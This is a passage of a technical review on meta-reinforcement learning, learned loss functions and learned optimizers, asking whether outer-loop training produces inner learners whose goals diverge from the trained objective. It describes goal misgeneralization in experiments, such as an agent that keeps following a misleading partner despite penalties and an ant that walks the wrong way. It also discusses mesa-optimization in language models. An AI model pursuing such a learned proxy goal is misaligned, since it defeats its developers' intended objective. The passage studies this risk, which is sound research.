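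These results support the first premise, since an outer loop that rewards only performance can produce a learner that nobody programmed. But the experimenters made this more likely by choosing tasks that an agent cannot do well without learning and by feeding the reward into the network. In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) argue that a second learner could also arise without a designed set of tasks. If a network with a limited number of memory states reads one endless stream of data, it must return to some state repeatedly. Each return resembles the start of a new task, so training on long stretches of the stream amounts to training on many tasks. They warn that what a network learns this way is hard to control. Their argument is mathematical and assumes a finite, deterministic world.

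### Dopamine as the outer loop

In 2018, Jane Wang and others proposed in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* that the brain has a similar arrangement. In their account, dopamine, a chemical signal linked to reward, slowly trains the connections of the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain important for planning. The trained region's activity then learns new tasks quickly by itself.

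In this model, both loops run within one animal's life. The evolution analogy instead makes evolution the outer loop and treats all the animal's learning as the inner loop. Combining the two gives three nested processes in humans. Evolution shapes what is rewarding, reward trains the cortex, and activity in the cortex adapts to the current task.

What people find rewarding could diverge from fitness, and what the cortex pursues could diverge from reward. The evolution argument mostly concerns the first divergence, while meta-reinforcement learning bears most directly on the second. A fast learner in the cortex that pursued reward perfectly would still leave the first in place.

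### Why training leads towards Bayes-optimal behaviour

Ortega and colleagues explain what kind of learner the outer loop favours. During training, the environments $e$ occur with certain frequencies $p(e)$. The network cannot see $e$, so whenever two lifetimes have had the same history so far, it must respond to them in the same way. The best response is the one that works best on average over all the environments that could have produced this history, weighted by how often they do. These weights are the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives:

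$$p(e\mid \text{history})\propto p(e)\,P(\text{history}\mid e).$$

For example, suppose each lifetime has a new coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After $h$ heads in $n$ tosses, the best estimate of the chance of another head is $(h+1)/(n+2)$, so two heads in three tosses give 3/5. This formula doesn't have to be programmed into a network trained to predict the next toss, because the network loses accuracy whenever it deviates from it. For an agent that acts, the best policy also takes into account what the agent can learn by trying an action. Such a policy is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no other policy gets more reward on average over the tasks that occur in training.

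The argument requires a network with enough memory and a training process that finds the best weights. Duan and colleagues' largest bandit problem shows that training can fail to find them.

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the theory on 14 tasks with known ideal solutions. Ten were prediction tasks and four were two-armed bandits, all with lifetimes of 20 steps. They trained ten networks per task. The networks made almost the same predictions as the ideal agent and earned almost the same rewards.

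Mikulik and colleagues then compared the networks' internal states with the ideal agent's. They tried to translate each network's memory into the tallies that the ideal agent keeps, such as the number of successes on each arm, and this generally worked. Translating the tallies back into the network's memory sometimes failed, probably because networks store separately some histories that the ideal agent treats as equal. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads lead to the same tally, but a network may store the order. In the bandit tasks, even untrained networks had memory states that were easy to translate, so a match between memories alone is weak evidence.

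In *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, Alver and Precup (2021) similarly conclude that the recurrent network's activity acts as a belief about which task the agent faces.

### What the second learner pursues

In these small tasks, the trained agents behaved as if they were trying to maximize the outer objective. This counts against the second premise, that the learner's objective differs from the outer one. It also contrasts with the best rewards for Hungry-Thirsty, which penalized thirst although only eating counted toward the outer objective. Singh and colleagues gave their agents a fixed learning algorithm, so the reward had to make up for its weaknesses. In meta-reinforcement learning, the outer loop can improve the learner directly, so a proxy is less necessary.

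But on the bandit tasks, Mikulik and colleagues compared behaviour only by the reward it earned. An agent with a different objective would also have passed their test if it earned the same reward in training.

Another of Wang and colleagues' experiments suggests that the reward input can serve mainly as a source of information. The agent had five pulls per lifetime on a bandit with 11 arms. One arm gave a reward of 5, nine gave 1, and the last gave between 0.1 and 1. The last arm's reward identified the best arm, so 0.2 meant arm 2 and 0.3 meant arm 3. The trained agent always pulled this informative arm first, although it gave the lowest average reward, and then pulled the best arm four times. This strategy yields an average total reward of 20.55, whereas an agent that ignores the informative arm and searches among the others can expect 11.

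An agent that repeated whatever had brought the most reward could not play this way. The trained agent uses a low reward to work out which arm to pull next. An agent that tries to maximize total reward would do this, but so would one that has learned to find the informative arm and pull whichever arm it indicates. The two would differ if the informative arm began to indicate an arm that gave a reward of −5. The first agent would leave that arm after one pull, while the second would keep pulling it, which would be a goal failure. Wang and colleagues did not run this test.

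### A prior that no longer fits

A Bayes-optimal agent starts with a prior, an assumption about how likely each kind of task is. Here the prior comes from the training tasks. It helps the agent learn similar tasks quickly but can mislead it on different ones.

Suppose an agent that keeps the tally $k$ moves to a bandit whose arms pay 70% and 90% of the time. Each of its training tasks had one good arm and one bad arm, so it counts each payout from the 70% arm as evidence against the 90% arm. If it breaks ties at random and plays forever, it has a 30% chance of settling permanently on the worse arm.

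Wang and colleagues observed the same kind of harm. They trained agents on four two-armed bandit tasks with linked arms, whose reward probabilities always added up to one. This training made all of the agents worse on independent arms, but better on linked arms than agents trained on independent ones.

These are competence failures because the agents still respond to rewards but draw the wrong conclusions from them. If the 70% arm stopped giving rewards, the agent with the tally would switch.

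An agent is harder to classify if it never tries arm 2 because that arm was never the better one in training. An observer cannot tell whether the agent expects low rewards from arm 2 or would avoid it whatever the rewards. The experimenter would have to force the agent to pull arm 2 a few times and see whether the rewards change its behaviour.

*Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) identifies a related weakness. Bayes-optimal agents act in new situations as if they knew how uncertain they should be. Its experiments used a modified training procedure to produce agents that behave differently when they recognize that they lack knowledge. Such caution could reduce the damage from a bad prior, but only if the agent noticed that its situation was new.

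### When training produces fixed behaviour

Meta-reinforcement learning doesn't always produce a learner. Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, studied when it does, using a bandit with a safe arm that always pays 0 and a risky arm. The risky arm's average payout $\mu$ changes between lifetimes and follows a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation $\sigma_p$. Single payouts vary around $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma_l$. If the agent tries the risky arm $n$ times at the start of a lifetime of $T$ pulls and then sticks with the arm that looks better, its expected total is

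$$-n+(T-n)\,\mathbb E\big[\mu\,P(\hat\mu>0)\big],$$

where $\hat\mu$ is its estimate of $\mu$ after the $n$ tries.

When $\sigma_p=1$, the risky arm is better in only 16% of lifetimes. If a single try reveals $\mu$ exactly, picking the better arm afterwards adds about 0.083 per pull on average, but the try loses 1 on average. Learning therefore increases the total payout only in lifetimes of at least 14 pulls, and random variation in the payouts raises this minimum.

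Lange and Sprekeler trained networks for many combinations of variety, noise and lifetime, and the results agreed with the theory. Some networks explored and then chose the better arm, while others always chose the safe arm, even in lifetimes when the risky arm was better. The change between the two types was abrupt. Close to the boundary, when 1,000 networks were trained on the same task from different random starts, some learned and the rest never tried the risky arm.

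*Risks from Learned Optimization* predicts that varied environments favour agents that learn. These results add the condition that an agent must live long enough to benefit from what it learns. Training can therefore produce fixed behaviour even where learning would be very useful, because learning would take too long.

To test how the length of a lifetime affects an agent's behavior, Lange and Sprekeler built a 6-by-6 grid with three invisible rewards. The smallest was always in the same place. The medium one could be in any of five places and the largest in any of 11, and neither moved during a lifetime. Whenever the agent reached a reward, it returned to the start. Agents trained on short lifetimes went to the small reward repeatedly. Those trained on longer lifetimes looked for the medium reward, and those trained on the longest looked for the largest. The researchers illustrate the three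 strategies with agents trained on lifetimes of 10, 20 and 50 steps.

When Lange and Sprekeler tested these agents over 100 steps, those trained on short lifetimes kept returning to the small reward. This resembles Sorg's Fish-or-Bait agent, which kept eating worms even when it had time to learn to fish. But Sorg's agent had a reward function that favoured worms, and nothing here shows that these agents preferred the small reward. That reward never moved in training, so a memorized route explains the behaviour equally well. This is better classified as a competence failure, since these agents had never learned to search. Moving the small reward would show whether they were seeking it or repeating a route.

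The more adaptive agents behaved more as if they had a goal. After finding the largest reward, they took a shorter route to it, and when too little time remained to reach it again, they went to the small one instead. But they too had adapted to a particular lifetime length, and their average reward per step fell when test lifetimes were shorter or longer than in training. An agent trained on long lifetimes, for example, may spend a short one exploring.

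### Training on a wider range of tasks

A wider range of training tasks gives the agent a broader prior. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) describes a 2022 experiment that created up to $2^{24}$ (almost 17 million) tasks from one set of images of handwritten digits. Each task scrambled the images in its own way and shuffled the labels. The paper reports that only networks that were large enough and trained on rich enough tasks acquired a way of learning that generalized. Scrambling makes the tasks symmetric, in that no input or label keeps its meaning from one task to the next, so the network gains nothing from memorizing a particular answer.

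The same approach led to larger agents. The review *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the approach's development up to DeepMind's 2023 Adaptive Agent, a memory-based agent trained on a vast range of tasks.

Recent papers usually use the term "in-context reinforcement learning" for learning that happens while a network's weights are frozen. The context is the record of past experience that the network receives as input. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that trained agents can improve as their context grows, even on tasks that differ significantly from those in training. The paper describes a reinforcement-learning process inside the network as the only plausible explanation.

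Some of these networks learn by imitating records of an existing reinforcement-learning algorithm. Their outer objective is accurate imitation, while the behaviour they acquire increases reward. The designers intended this difference, which is one of form. An agent that learns only from old records depends heavily on their quality. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that an agent needs expert examples less if it can gather more experience of its own.

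Broader training makes competence failures less likely, but it reduces goal failures only if some tasks separate the intended goal from the cues that usually accompany it. If millions of mazes all have their reward under a red lamp, an agent can become very good at exploring mazes and still have no reason to distinguish the lamp from the reward.

### Following the reward or the old target

Moving the reward after training is the most direct way to find out which of the two an agent pursues. Wang and colleagues did something similar with a two-armed bandit whose arms swapped reward probabilities during a lifetime, quickly in some lifetimes and slowly in others. The trained agent followed the swaps and adapted faster when they were more frequent. However, it had been trained on such swaps, so this shows only that an agent can learn to follow a moving reward if the reward moves in training.

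Shah and colleagues' agent, which visits coloured spheres, comes closer to a real test because it had to work out the correct order in each new episode. It still kept following a misleading partner despite the penalties, which was a goal failure.

The Bayesian account offers the explanation that following the partner was always right in training, so a penalty was never a reason to stop following. An agent can be close to optimal for its training tasks and still have a goal failure in a new one if its prior gives no probability to the partner being wrong. The account also predicts that mixing in some unreliable partners during training would teach the agent to pay attention to penalties.

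Researchers have also reversed rewards for language models, which learn from the text in their context without changing their weights. *TR-ICRL* (2026) states the common hypothesis that a fixed network does reinforcement learning as it processes this text. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, tested this hypothesis by showing models their earlier attempts at programming tasks and a text-based science game, each with its score. They compared true scores with reversed scores, random scores and no scores.

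The model that Kwon and colleagues followed through repeated attempts improved in all four conditions, and reversing the scores made little difference. In a second test, they gave six models fixed sets of earlier attempts at programming tasks and examined 360 pairs of a model and a task. In 213 pairs, the model did no better with earlier attempts and their true scores than with no earlier attempts. In 133, the model improved but did at least as well with random or reversed scores. True scores worked better than both in only 14. The 133 include ties, so tasks in which every condition led to a perfect program would make scores look less useful than they are.

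Kwon and colleagues also measured how often one model repeated an earlier program. When the model couldn't see its earlier attempts, it reproduced the worst one 0.7% of the time. This rose to 3.1% when it saw the attempts without scores, and was 2.5% when it also saw the true scores. The model therefore took some account of the scores, but seeing the attempts had a larger effect.

Ignoring a reversed score isn't necessarily a failure of either kind. The models had a description of the programming task, so they could judge a program without its score, and a model that tries to solve the task should disregard a false score. These models also weren't meta-trained in the way Duan and colleagues' agents were, with the reward input as the main clue to the task. Kwon and colleagues leave open whether models trained specifically for in-context reinforcement learning would respond more strongly to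 reward.

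## Learned loss functions and optimizers outside their training conditions

A meta-trained recurrent network stores its way of learning and its habits in the same weights, so when it does badly on a new task, it is hard to tell which one caused the failure. In other experiments, the outer loop learns only the agents' learning rule, and every agent starts from random weights. Researchers can then freeze the rule, test it on unfamiliar tasks, with larger networks or over longer training runs, and score the results by the original outer objective.

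The learned rule can be a loss function, which computes the number that an agent's training is meant to reduce. It can also be an update rule, which directly specifies how weights or outputs should change. Researchers call an update rule a learned optimizer if it is meant for training neural networks in general.

With a learned loss $L_\theta$, the outer loop faces a bilevel problem, meaning one optimization inside another:

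$$\theta^*=\arg\max_\theta\;\mathbb E_{e\sim p}\big[F(\phi^*_e)\big],\qquad \phi^*_e=\arg\min_\phi L_\theta(\phi,e).$$

The agent tries to minimize the learned loss in environment $e$ over its weights $\phi$, and the outer loop searches for the loss that gives such agents the best average score. In practice, agents rarely reach the minimum. They take a limited number of steps, $\phi_{t+1}=\phi_t-\alpha\nabla_\phi L_\theta(\phi_t,e)$, and the outer loop scores them with the weights they have after the last step.

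### One unrolled step

Suppose an agent has a single weight $\phi$, which starts at 0, and its score is $F=-(\phi-3)^2$, so the best value is 3. The learned loss is $\tfrac12(\phi-\theta)^2$, which pulls the weight towards $\theta$. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step gives

$$\phi_1=\phi_0-0.1(\phi_0-\theta)=0.9\,\phi_0+0.1\,\theta.$$

To improve $\theta$, the outer loop traces its effect on the score back through this step:

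$$\frac{dF}{d\theta}=-2(\phi_1-3)\times0.1.$$

If $\theta=1$, the agent ends up at 0.1 and the slope is 0.58, so the outer loop raises $\theta$. It continues past 3 to 30, because a single step covers only a tenth of the distance to $\theta$, and an agent with one step to get from 0 to 3 does best by aiming at 30. With ten steps per lifetime, the best $\theta$ is 4.6, and with a hundred it is almost exactly 3.

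An agent with $\theta=30$ that gets more than one step moves on to 5.7 and eventually settles at 30. Its score there is −729, compared with −9 before any training. The agent has reduced its loss perfectly throughout, so the failure is in its goal, and a longer lifetime is enough to cause it. If lifetimes began where earlier ones ended, overshooting would lower the score and the outer loop would move $\theta$ back towards 3.

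### Losses for simulated robots

Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Evolved Policy Gradients*, evolved a loss function for simulated robots that hop, walk or reach for a target. The loss is a neural network that takes as input up to 1,024 steps of the agent's recent experience. In each of 5,000 rounds, the outer loop tried 64 altered versions of the loss on 256 newly initialized agents, then moved the loss towards the versions whose agents scored highest at the end of training. For the first 500 rounds, it also mixed in a standard hand-designed loss, with decreasing weight, to get learning started.

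The learned loss trained agents faster than PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, and to higher scores. In several of the tasks it did this without receiving any reward as input. Gravity, friction and body mass varied across the hopper tasks, but agents always earned reward by hopping forward, so the loss could encode this.

This builds the goal into the learned loss. If the experimenters began to reward backward hopping, a loss that doesn't take reward as an input would presumably still produce agents that hop forward skilfully. Houthooft and colleagues did not test this. When they trained on some hoppers rewarded for going forward and others for going backward, they had to add reward to the loss's inputs, and the agents then tried both directions before settling on the right one.

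They did test a change of target. A four-legged "ant" had to reach targets that, during meta-training, always lay to its right. Afterwards the targets lay to its left:

| What the outer loop had learned | Behaviour with targets on the left |
|---|---|
| A recurrent network, as in *RL²* | Walks right, but more slowly than before |
| Starting weights for ordinary reinforcement learning (MAML) | Walks right after one update, and improves slowly with ten |
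| A loss function | New agents learn to reach the targets |

The recurrent network's behaviour fits the behavioural definition of goal failure because the ant still walks well but goes the wrong way. However, a fixed habit of walking right would produce the same behaviour. Houthooft and colleagues interpret the ant's lower speed as a sign that the network detected unusual rewards. The learned loss did better partly because it received the target's position as an input and its agents had no old habits to unlearn.

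A loss evolved for hoppers that received 128 updates made them worse when training continued beyond that point, and eventually their performance crashed. Starting each lifetime during meta-training from a randomly chosen policy that an earlier lifetime had produced fixed this. The same change brings $\theta$ back towards 3 in the one-weight example, so the crash could be a goal failure of the same kind, with the loss still changing the policy in a direction that was useful only early on. It could equally be instability, since the falling scores in the learning curves fit both explanations.

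Kirsch, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2019), in *Improving Generalization in Meta Reinforcement Learning using Learned Objectives*, replaced evolution with meta-gradients in a system called MetaGenRL. Each agent has a critic, a network that estimates future reward and learns by a standard method. The outer loop changes the policy by one step of the learned loss and asks the critic whether the new policy is better:

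$$\nabla_\theta\,Q\big(s,\pi_{\phi'}(s)\big),\qquad \phi'=\phi-\nabla_\phi L_\theta.$$

Scoring a single update doesn't require running complete lifetimes, so it takes much less compute than evolution. The agents keep their policies between outer updates, so the loss has to suit experienced agents as well as beginners. This should discourage the overshooting in the one-weight example, even though each score covers only one update.

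Kirsch and colleagues report that their loss could train new agents in entirely different simulated-robot environments, in some cases better than human-designed algorithms, while the recurrent network of *RL²* overfitted. They say the loss generalized because it has only 15,000 parameters, compared with 384,000 for the policy and critic, and because the outer loop cannot change the policy directly, which makes it hard to store solutions to particular tasks. The small loss acts as a bottleneck, much like a compact genome. It also receives rewards and the critic's estimates, so it does not need to store what the agent should pursue.

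### Update rules for reinforcement learning

MetaGenRL still relies on a value function that people designed. Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, let the outer loop find a substitute. In their system, Learned Policy Gradient, each agent outputs its action probabilities and a list of 30 numbers $y$ that have no assigned meaning. The learned rule reads the agent's experience backwards and returns two things: a signal $\hat\pi$ for how much more or less likely to make the chosen action, and a target $\hat y$ for the 30 numbers. The agent then moves its weights in the direction

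$$\Delta\phi\propto\mathbb E\big[\hat\pi\,\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(a\mid s)-\alpha_y\nabla_\phi D_{\mathrm{KL}}(y_\phi(s)\,\|\,\hat y)\big],$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the agent's numbers are from the target. The rule sees rewards, the ends of episodes and the agent's own outputs, but not what the world looks like or which action the agent took. It therefore fits any environment with a choice of actions.

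The outer loop scored the rule only on reward. The 30 numbers affected behaviour only once the rule began to use them, yet they came to work like a value function. High numbers appeared near rewarding places and spread to the places around them. A simple network could recover the true values from them almost as accurately as from a standard algorithm's estimates. When Oh and colleagues started the numbers from two different random settings, the rule brought both to nearly the same result.

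Here selection produced an internal standard that nobody had built in, which the experiments with evolved evaluation networks could not show. The standard closely matches the outer objective. The agents' prediction of future reward differs from that objective only in form, much as Chalmers's evolved delta rule did.

Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, got a similar result with formulas in place of networks. Their search, run from scratch on simple control tasks and grid worlds, rediscovered temporal-difference learning, the textbook method of moving each value estimate towards the reward received plus the next estimate. Two more formulas, developed by the search from an existing algorithm, also worked on Atari games. People can read such formulas directly. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* made a learned neural rule readable too, by analysing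 it and writing down a short formula based on what it did.

The Learned Policy Gradient rule was meta-trained only in 15 toy environments, ten of them small grid worlds. It beat the standard algorithm A2C on most of the 15. On Atari games, which are far more complex, it trained agents to superhuman scores in 14 games but did worse than A2C overall. Its agents learned slowly in Breakout and settled too early on a mediocre strategy in Yars' Revenge. These look like competence failures. Atari performance rose quickly as toy environments were added to the meta-training, especially ones in which the first action determined a reward at the end of the episode.

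A much larger successor, DiscoRL, appeared in *Nature* in 2025. On the project's web page, *disco rl*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) describe two rules. They trained the first, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and tested it on two collections outside its training set, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They added those collections to the training set for the second, Disco103. They tested both rules on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, three games with very different observations and actions. They report that the rules match or beat the best existing ones on several benchmarks, and that performance improves with the number and variety of training environments. DiscoRL's agents learn to predict, among other things, upcoming large rewards and how random their own future actions will be.

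An independent comparison is less flattering. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, trained small agents with Disco103 and with DQN, a version of Q-learning for neural networks. He also tested a rule of his own, which he had meta-trained on 16 artificial games whose dynamics and rewards came from random neural networks. The scores are averages over five agents:

| Task | Gaspard's rule before meta-training | Gaspard's rule | Disco103 | DQN |
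|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Q*bert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

Disco103 outscored DQN in two of six games, and its lead in one of them, Seaquest, was small compared with the spread between agents. Its developers had trained large agents on images for 20 to 200 million steps, whereas the agents in this test were small, received the game's memory as numbers and trained for 4 million steps. Disco103's training had included Breakout, but its agents scored barely higher there than the untrained rule.

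Gaspard's own rule did better than its untrained version on all six tasks, although its training games shared nothing with them except rewards to collect. Results varied widely between agents. In Space Invaders, three agents scored around 280, while the other two scored 19 and 34, far below agents trained with the random rule, and it is unclear from the scores what those two were doing.

### What short training runs select for

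Outer loops usually score short training runs to save computation. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) showed that scoring short runs systematically favours rules that perform badly over long ones.

They begin with a noisy quadratic, a bowl-shaped loss whose lowest point appears to jump about at random from step to step, as it does when a network trains on small batches of data. Each direction $i$ has a curvature $h_i$ and noise with variance $\sigma_i^2$. If $A_i$ is the expected squared distance from the true minimum, one step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\alpha$ changes it to

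$$A_i'=(1-\alpha h_i)^2A_i+\alpha^2h_i^2\sigma_i^2,$$

and the expected loss, above the part that noise makes unavoidable, is $\tfrac12\sum_i h_iA_i$. The first term is progress and the second is noise that the step lets in.

Take two directions, a steep one with $h=1$ and a flat one with $h=0.01$, and set $\sigma_i^2=1/h_i$ as Wu and colleagues do. Let the squared distances start at 1 and 400, which gives a loss of 2.5. A cautious rate of 0.1 and a bold rate of 1 then compare as follows:

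| Steps | Loss with rate 0.1 | Loss with rate 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 | 2.46 |
| 10 | 2.04 | 2.14 |
| 100 | 1.66 | 0.77 |

The small learning rate quickly reduces the loss along the steep direction, where the large rate keeps overshooting. But it makes little progress along the flat direction, which accounts for most of the loss. An outer loop will select the small rate if it scores ten steps and the large rate if it scores a hundred. The best of these options is to use the large rate for 80 steps and the small rate for the last 20, which reduces the loss to 0.42.

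Wu and colleagues ran a version with 1,000 directions for 250 steps. A schedule of learning rates and momentum that they optimized for the final loss reached a final loss of 4.25. The best fixed setting reached 42.19, and a short-sighted schedule that always minimized the loss one step ahead reached 63.86. The short-sighted schedule's disadvantage requires both noise and uneven curvature. Without noise, it did as well as the optimized one.

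Real networks behaved the same way. For a small network that classifies handwritten digits, the researchers chose learning-rate schedules by the loss after 100, 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 steps, then ran each schedule for 20,000 steps. The schedule chosen for 100 steps was ahead at the beginning but ended with a training loss more than a thousand times that of the schedule chosen for the full run.

A divergent training run is a competence failure. Short-horizon bias is closer to the pursuit of a proxy, because the schedule still lowers the loss quickly, which is what the outer loop scored. The same problem arose with Sorg's Fish-or-Bait agent when its reward was chosen for too short a life. But the schedule does what it was selected to do, and the gap is between the short-run loss that the researchers scored and the long-run loss that they cared about. The bias is therefore poor support for the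 premise that selection produces learners with objectives of their own. A learning-rate schedule is also just a few numbers, and calling anything in it an objective is a stretch.

One remedy is to give the learned rule the length of training as an input. Jackson, Lu and colleagues (2024) did this for Learned Policy Gradient and another learned rule in *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. The rules then changed their behaviour over the course of training and worked better at training lengths not used in meta-training. Evolution produced rules that changed in this way, while the usual meta-gradients did not. The choice of outer loop can therefore affect how well a rule generalizes, even if the objective stays the same.

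### Optimizers on larger models and longer runs

A learned optimizer has less freedom than a learned loss. People choose the loss, and at every step the optimizer turns the loss's gradient $g$ into a change in the weights, $\Delta\phi=f_\theta(g)$. Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, used a small recurrent network for $f_\theta$ and trained it on runs of 100 steps. It still worked on networks with twice as many hidden units or an additional layer, but failed when they changed the activation function.

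Six years later, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) tried to overcome this fragility through scale. They meta-trained an optimizer called VeLO on a wide variety of tasks, using about 4,000 TPU-months (months of work by one of Google's AI chips), and presented it as needing no tuning. In an independent test, *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) found that VeLO had an important setting that users must tune for each problem. They also found that it neither reliably found better solutions than its competitors nor reduced the training loss faster.

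Later projects improved the design instead. Thérien, Joseph and colleagues (2024), in *μLO*, scaled the optimizer's updates to the width of the network, which helped the optimizer train networks wider than those in meta-training. Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues (2025), in *Celo*, aimed for similarly broad generalization on a small computing budget. *Celo2* (2026) reports successful training of a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, a million times the size of the tasks used for meta-training. Its longest runs lasted 50,000 steps, 25 times as long as in meta-training and longer than the tests in *μLO* and *Celo*. The results depended heavily on details of architecture and meta-training.

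*Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History (2026)* tests a learned optimizer on longer runs. The optimizer was meta-trained only on 160-step runs and then trained unfamiliar language models for 100,000 steps, 625 times as long. It also outperformed Adam, the most common hand-designed optimizer, on an image-recognition task with a larger model than any used in its meta-training.

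Wu and colleagues expected that rules scored over short runs would probably fail over much longer ones unless something corrected the bias. These two results show that such failure is avoidable, but the bias may remain, because an optimizer that converges over 100,000 steps can still be slower than one chosen for runs of that length.

In *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2021) examined how several learned optimizers work. On simple tasks, the optimizers used mechanisms that human designers also use: momentum, limits on very large gradients, learning-rate schedules, and learning rates that adapt to the shape of the loss surface. These all help reduce whatever loss the optimizer is working on, and the analysis found nothing like a goal of the optimizer's own.

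### When the reward changes

Most tests of learned rules change the task but keep the same criterion for success. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, changed the reward. He examined Disco103 in small, controlled environments such as Catch, where the agent moves a paddle to catch a falling ball. In one test, he reversed the sign of the reward in the middle of an agent's life, so that behaviour that had been rewarded was now penalised.

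Agents trained with Disco103 recovered almost the best possible score, as did those trained with A2C. So the rule had not stored a preference for the old outcome. An agent's policy was wrong immediately after the switch, but the rule kept using the reward to update the policy, and the agent learned the new task. When Luo instead reversed the agents' observations, Disco103 again reached 0.99 of the best score, while A2C reached only 0.33.

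Disco103 failed in a different way. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best behaviour unchanged but can disrupt learning. On Catch, Disco103 coped with multipliers from 0.001 to 1,000. The rule carries a memory from one update to the next, and when Luo kept resetting this memory to zero, the rule coped only with multipliers from 1 to 1,000. He also gave new agents a memory from training at the opposite extreme of reward scale. With rewards a thousandth of their normal size, these agents scored 0.53 if the memory could change and 0.02 if he kept restoring it. An agent that cannot learn because its rewards are too small is incompetent at that scale, and nothing indicates that it was pursuing another goal.

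None of these studies shows a learned loss or update rule competently optimizing something other than its outer objective. The ant that walked the wrong way comes closest, but its outer loop had trained a policy along with a way of learning. The rules that carried over best take the current reward or gradient as input, so their input changes when the objective does. The exception is the evolved loss for hoppers, which did not take reward as input, but the decisive test of reversing its objective is missing.

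The absence is also partly due to what researchers measured. They scored new agents by reward or loss, and either kind of failure could produce a poor score. Many different networks can also reach the same low loss on the training data yet behave differently elsewhere. A learned optimizer influences which of these networks training produces, but comparing final losses would not reveal whether it consistently favors one kind.

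## How far the results carry over to training language models

Developers train language models with much less nesting than these experiments use. In pretraining, gradient descent adjusts a model's weights so that it predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, in a very large body of text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to reward answers that people or other models rate highly, or that pass an automatic check such as tests for a computer program. Finally, they usually freeze the weights and release the model.

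The fourth premise of the evolution analogy is that AI training resembles human evolution in whatever makes learners' objectives diverge from the outer objective. Testing this premise requires deciding which part of AI training corresponds to evolution, and researchers disagree about that.

### Where evolution might fit

| | Outer loop | Inner loop | Closest experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context mapping | Gradient descent on the model's weights | What the model works out from its context with fixed weights | Meta-trained recurrent networks |
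| Lifetime mapping | Engineers who revise code, data and rewards between training runs | One whole training run | Evolved rewards, learned losses and update rules |
| Single-level view | Gradient descent on the model's weights | None | Agents trained once and then moved to a new environment |

*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (Byrnes, 2021) defends the lifetime mapping. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) Byrnes compares the human genome to the code for training an agent, a human lifetime to the training run, and an adult's thinking to the trained agent. The engineers who write the code then take evolution's role. The discussion *Natural selection vs gradient descent* also raises the possibility that gradient descent corresponds to the learning rule evolution found for brains, rather than to evolution itself.

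Buckman argues the opposite in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*. He points out that, under a few assumptions, natural selection on average changes each trait in the direction of the fitness gradient, so gradient descent calculates the same update far more efficiently. But this argument is about how the outer loop updates a system, and it leaves open whether that system contains a learner.

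The single-level view does not refute the argument either, because a network can be a mesa-optimizer in the sense of *Risks from Learned Optimization* even if it never learns anything after training. The paper distinguishes this from meta-optimization, where the task is to produce a good optimizer. Most nested simulations are closer to meta-optimization, because the experimenter selects for learning. They show what such selection produces, but not how often ordinary training produces an unintended optimizer.

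### Learning inside the context

Researchers have found at least one case where a transformer's inner learning follows a known algorithm. Suppose the context contains $N$ examples $(x_i,y_i)$ of a linear rule, followed by a new input $x$. A learner that starts with all its weights at zero and takes one step of gradient descent on the squared error over the examples will predict

$$\hat y=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\cdot x),$$

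where $\eta$ is the learning rate. A transformer's attention layers add up information from earlier positions in the context, each weighted by how well it matches the current position. In a simplified, linear form, this sum is $\sum_i v_i\,(k_i\cdot q)$. The two formulas are identical if the layer uses $x_i$ as the key $k_i$, $x$ as the query $q$, and $\eta y_i/N$ as the value $v_i$. With the examples 1→2 and 2→4, a learning rate of 0.4 and a new input of 3, both give $0.2\,(6+24)=6$, which is correct.

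In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) showed how a linear attention layer can carry out one step of gradient descent. They then trained small transformers on many regression tasks, and a single linear attention layer made almost the same predictions as one step of gradient descent. We can write down the inner objective of such a network, which is the squared error on the examples in its context. This differs only in form from the outer objective, which is the error on the new input. The same is true of the delta rule that Chalmers evolved.

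Later work disputes how far the resemblance to gradient descent extends. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that deeper transformers on the same kind of problem converge more like Newton's method, which also uses the curvature of the error and needs far fewer steps. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) tested LLaMA-7B, a language model trained on ordinary text, and found that its answers depended on the order of the examples, unlike the results of gradient descent on the whole set.

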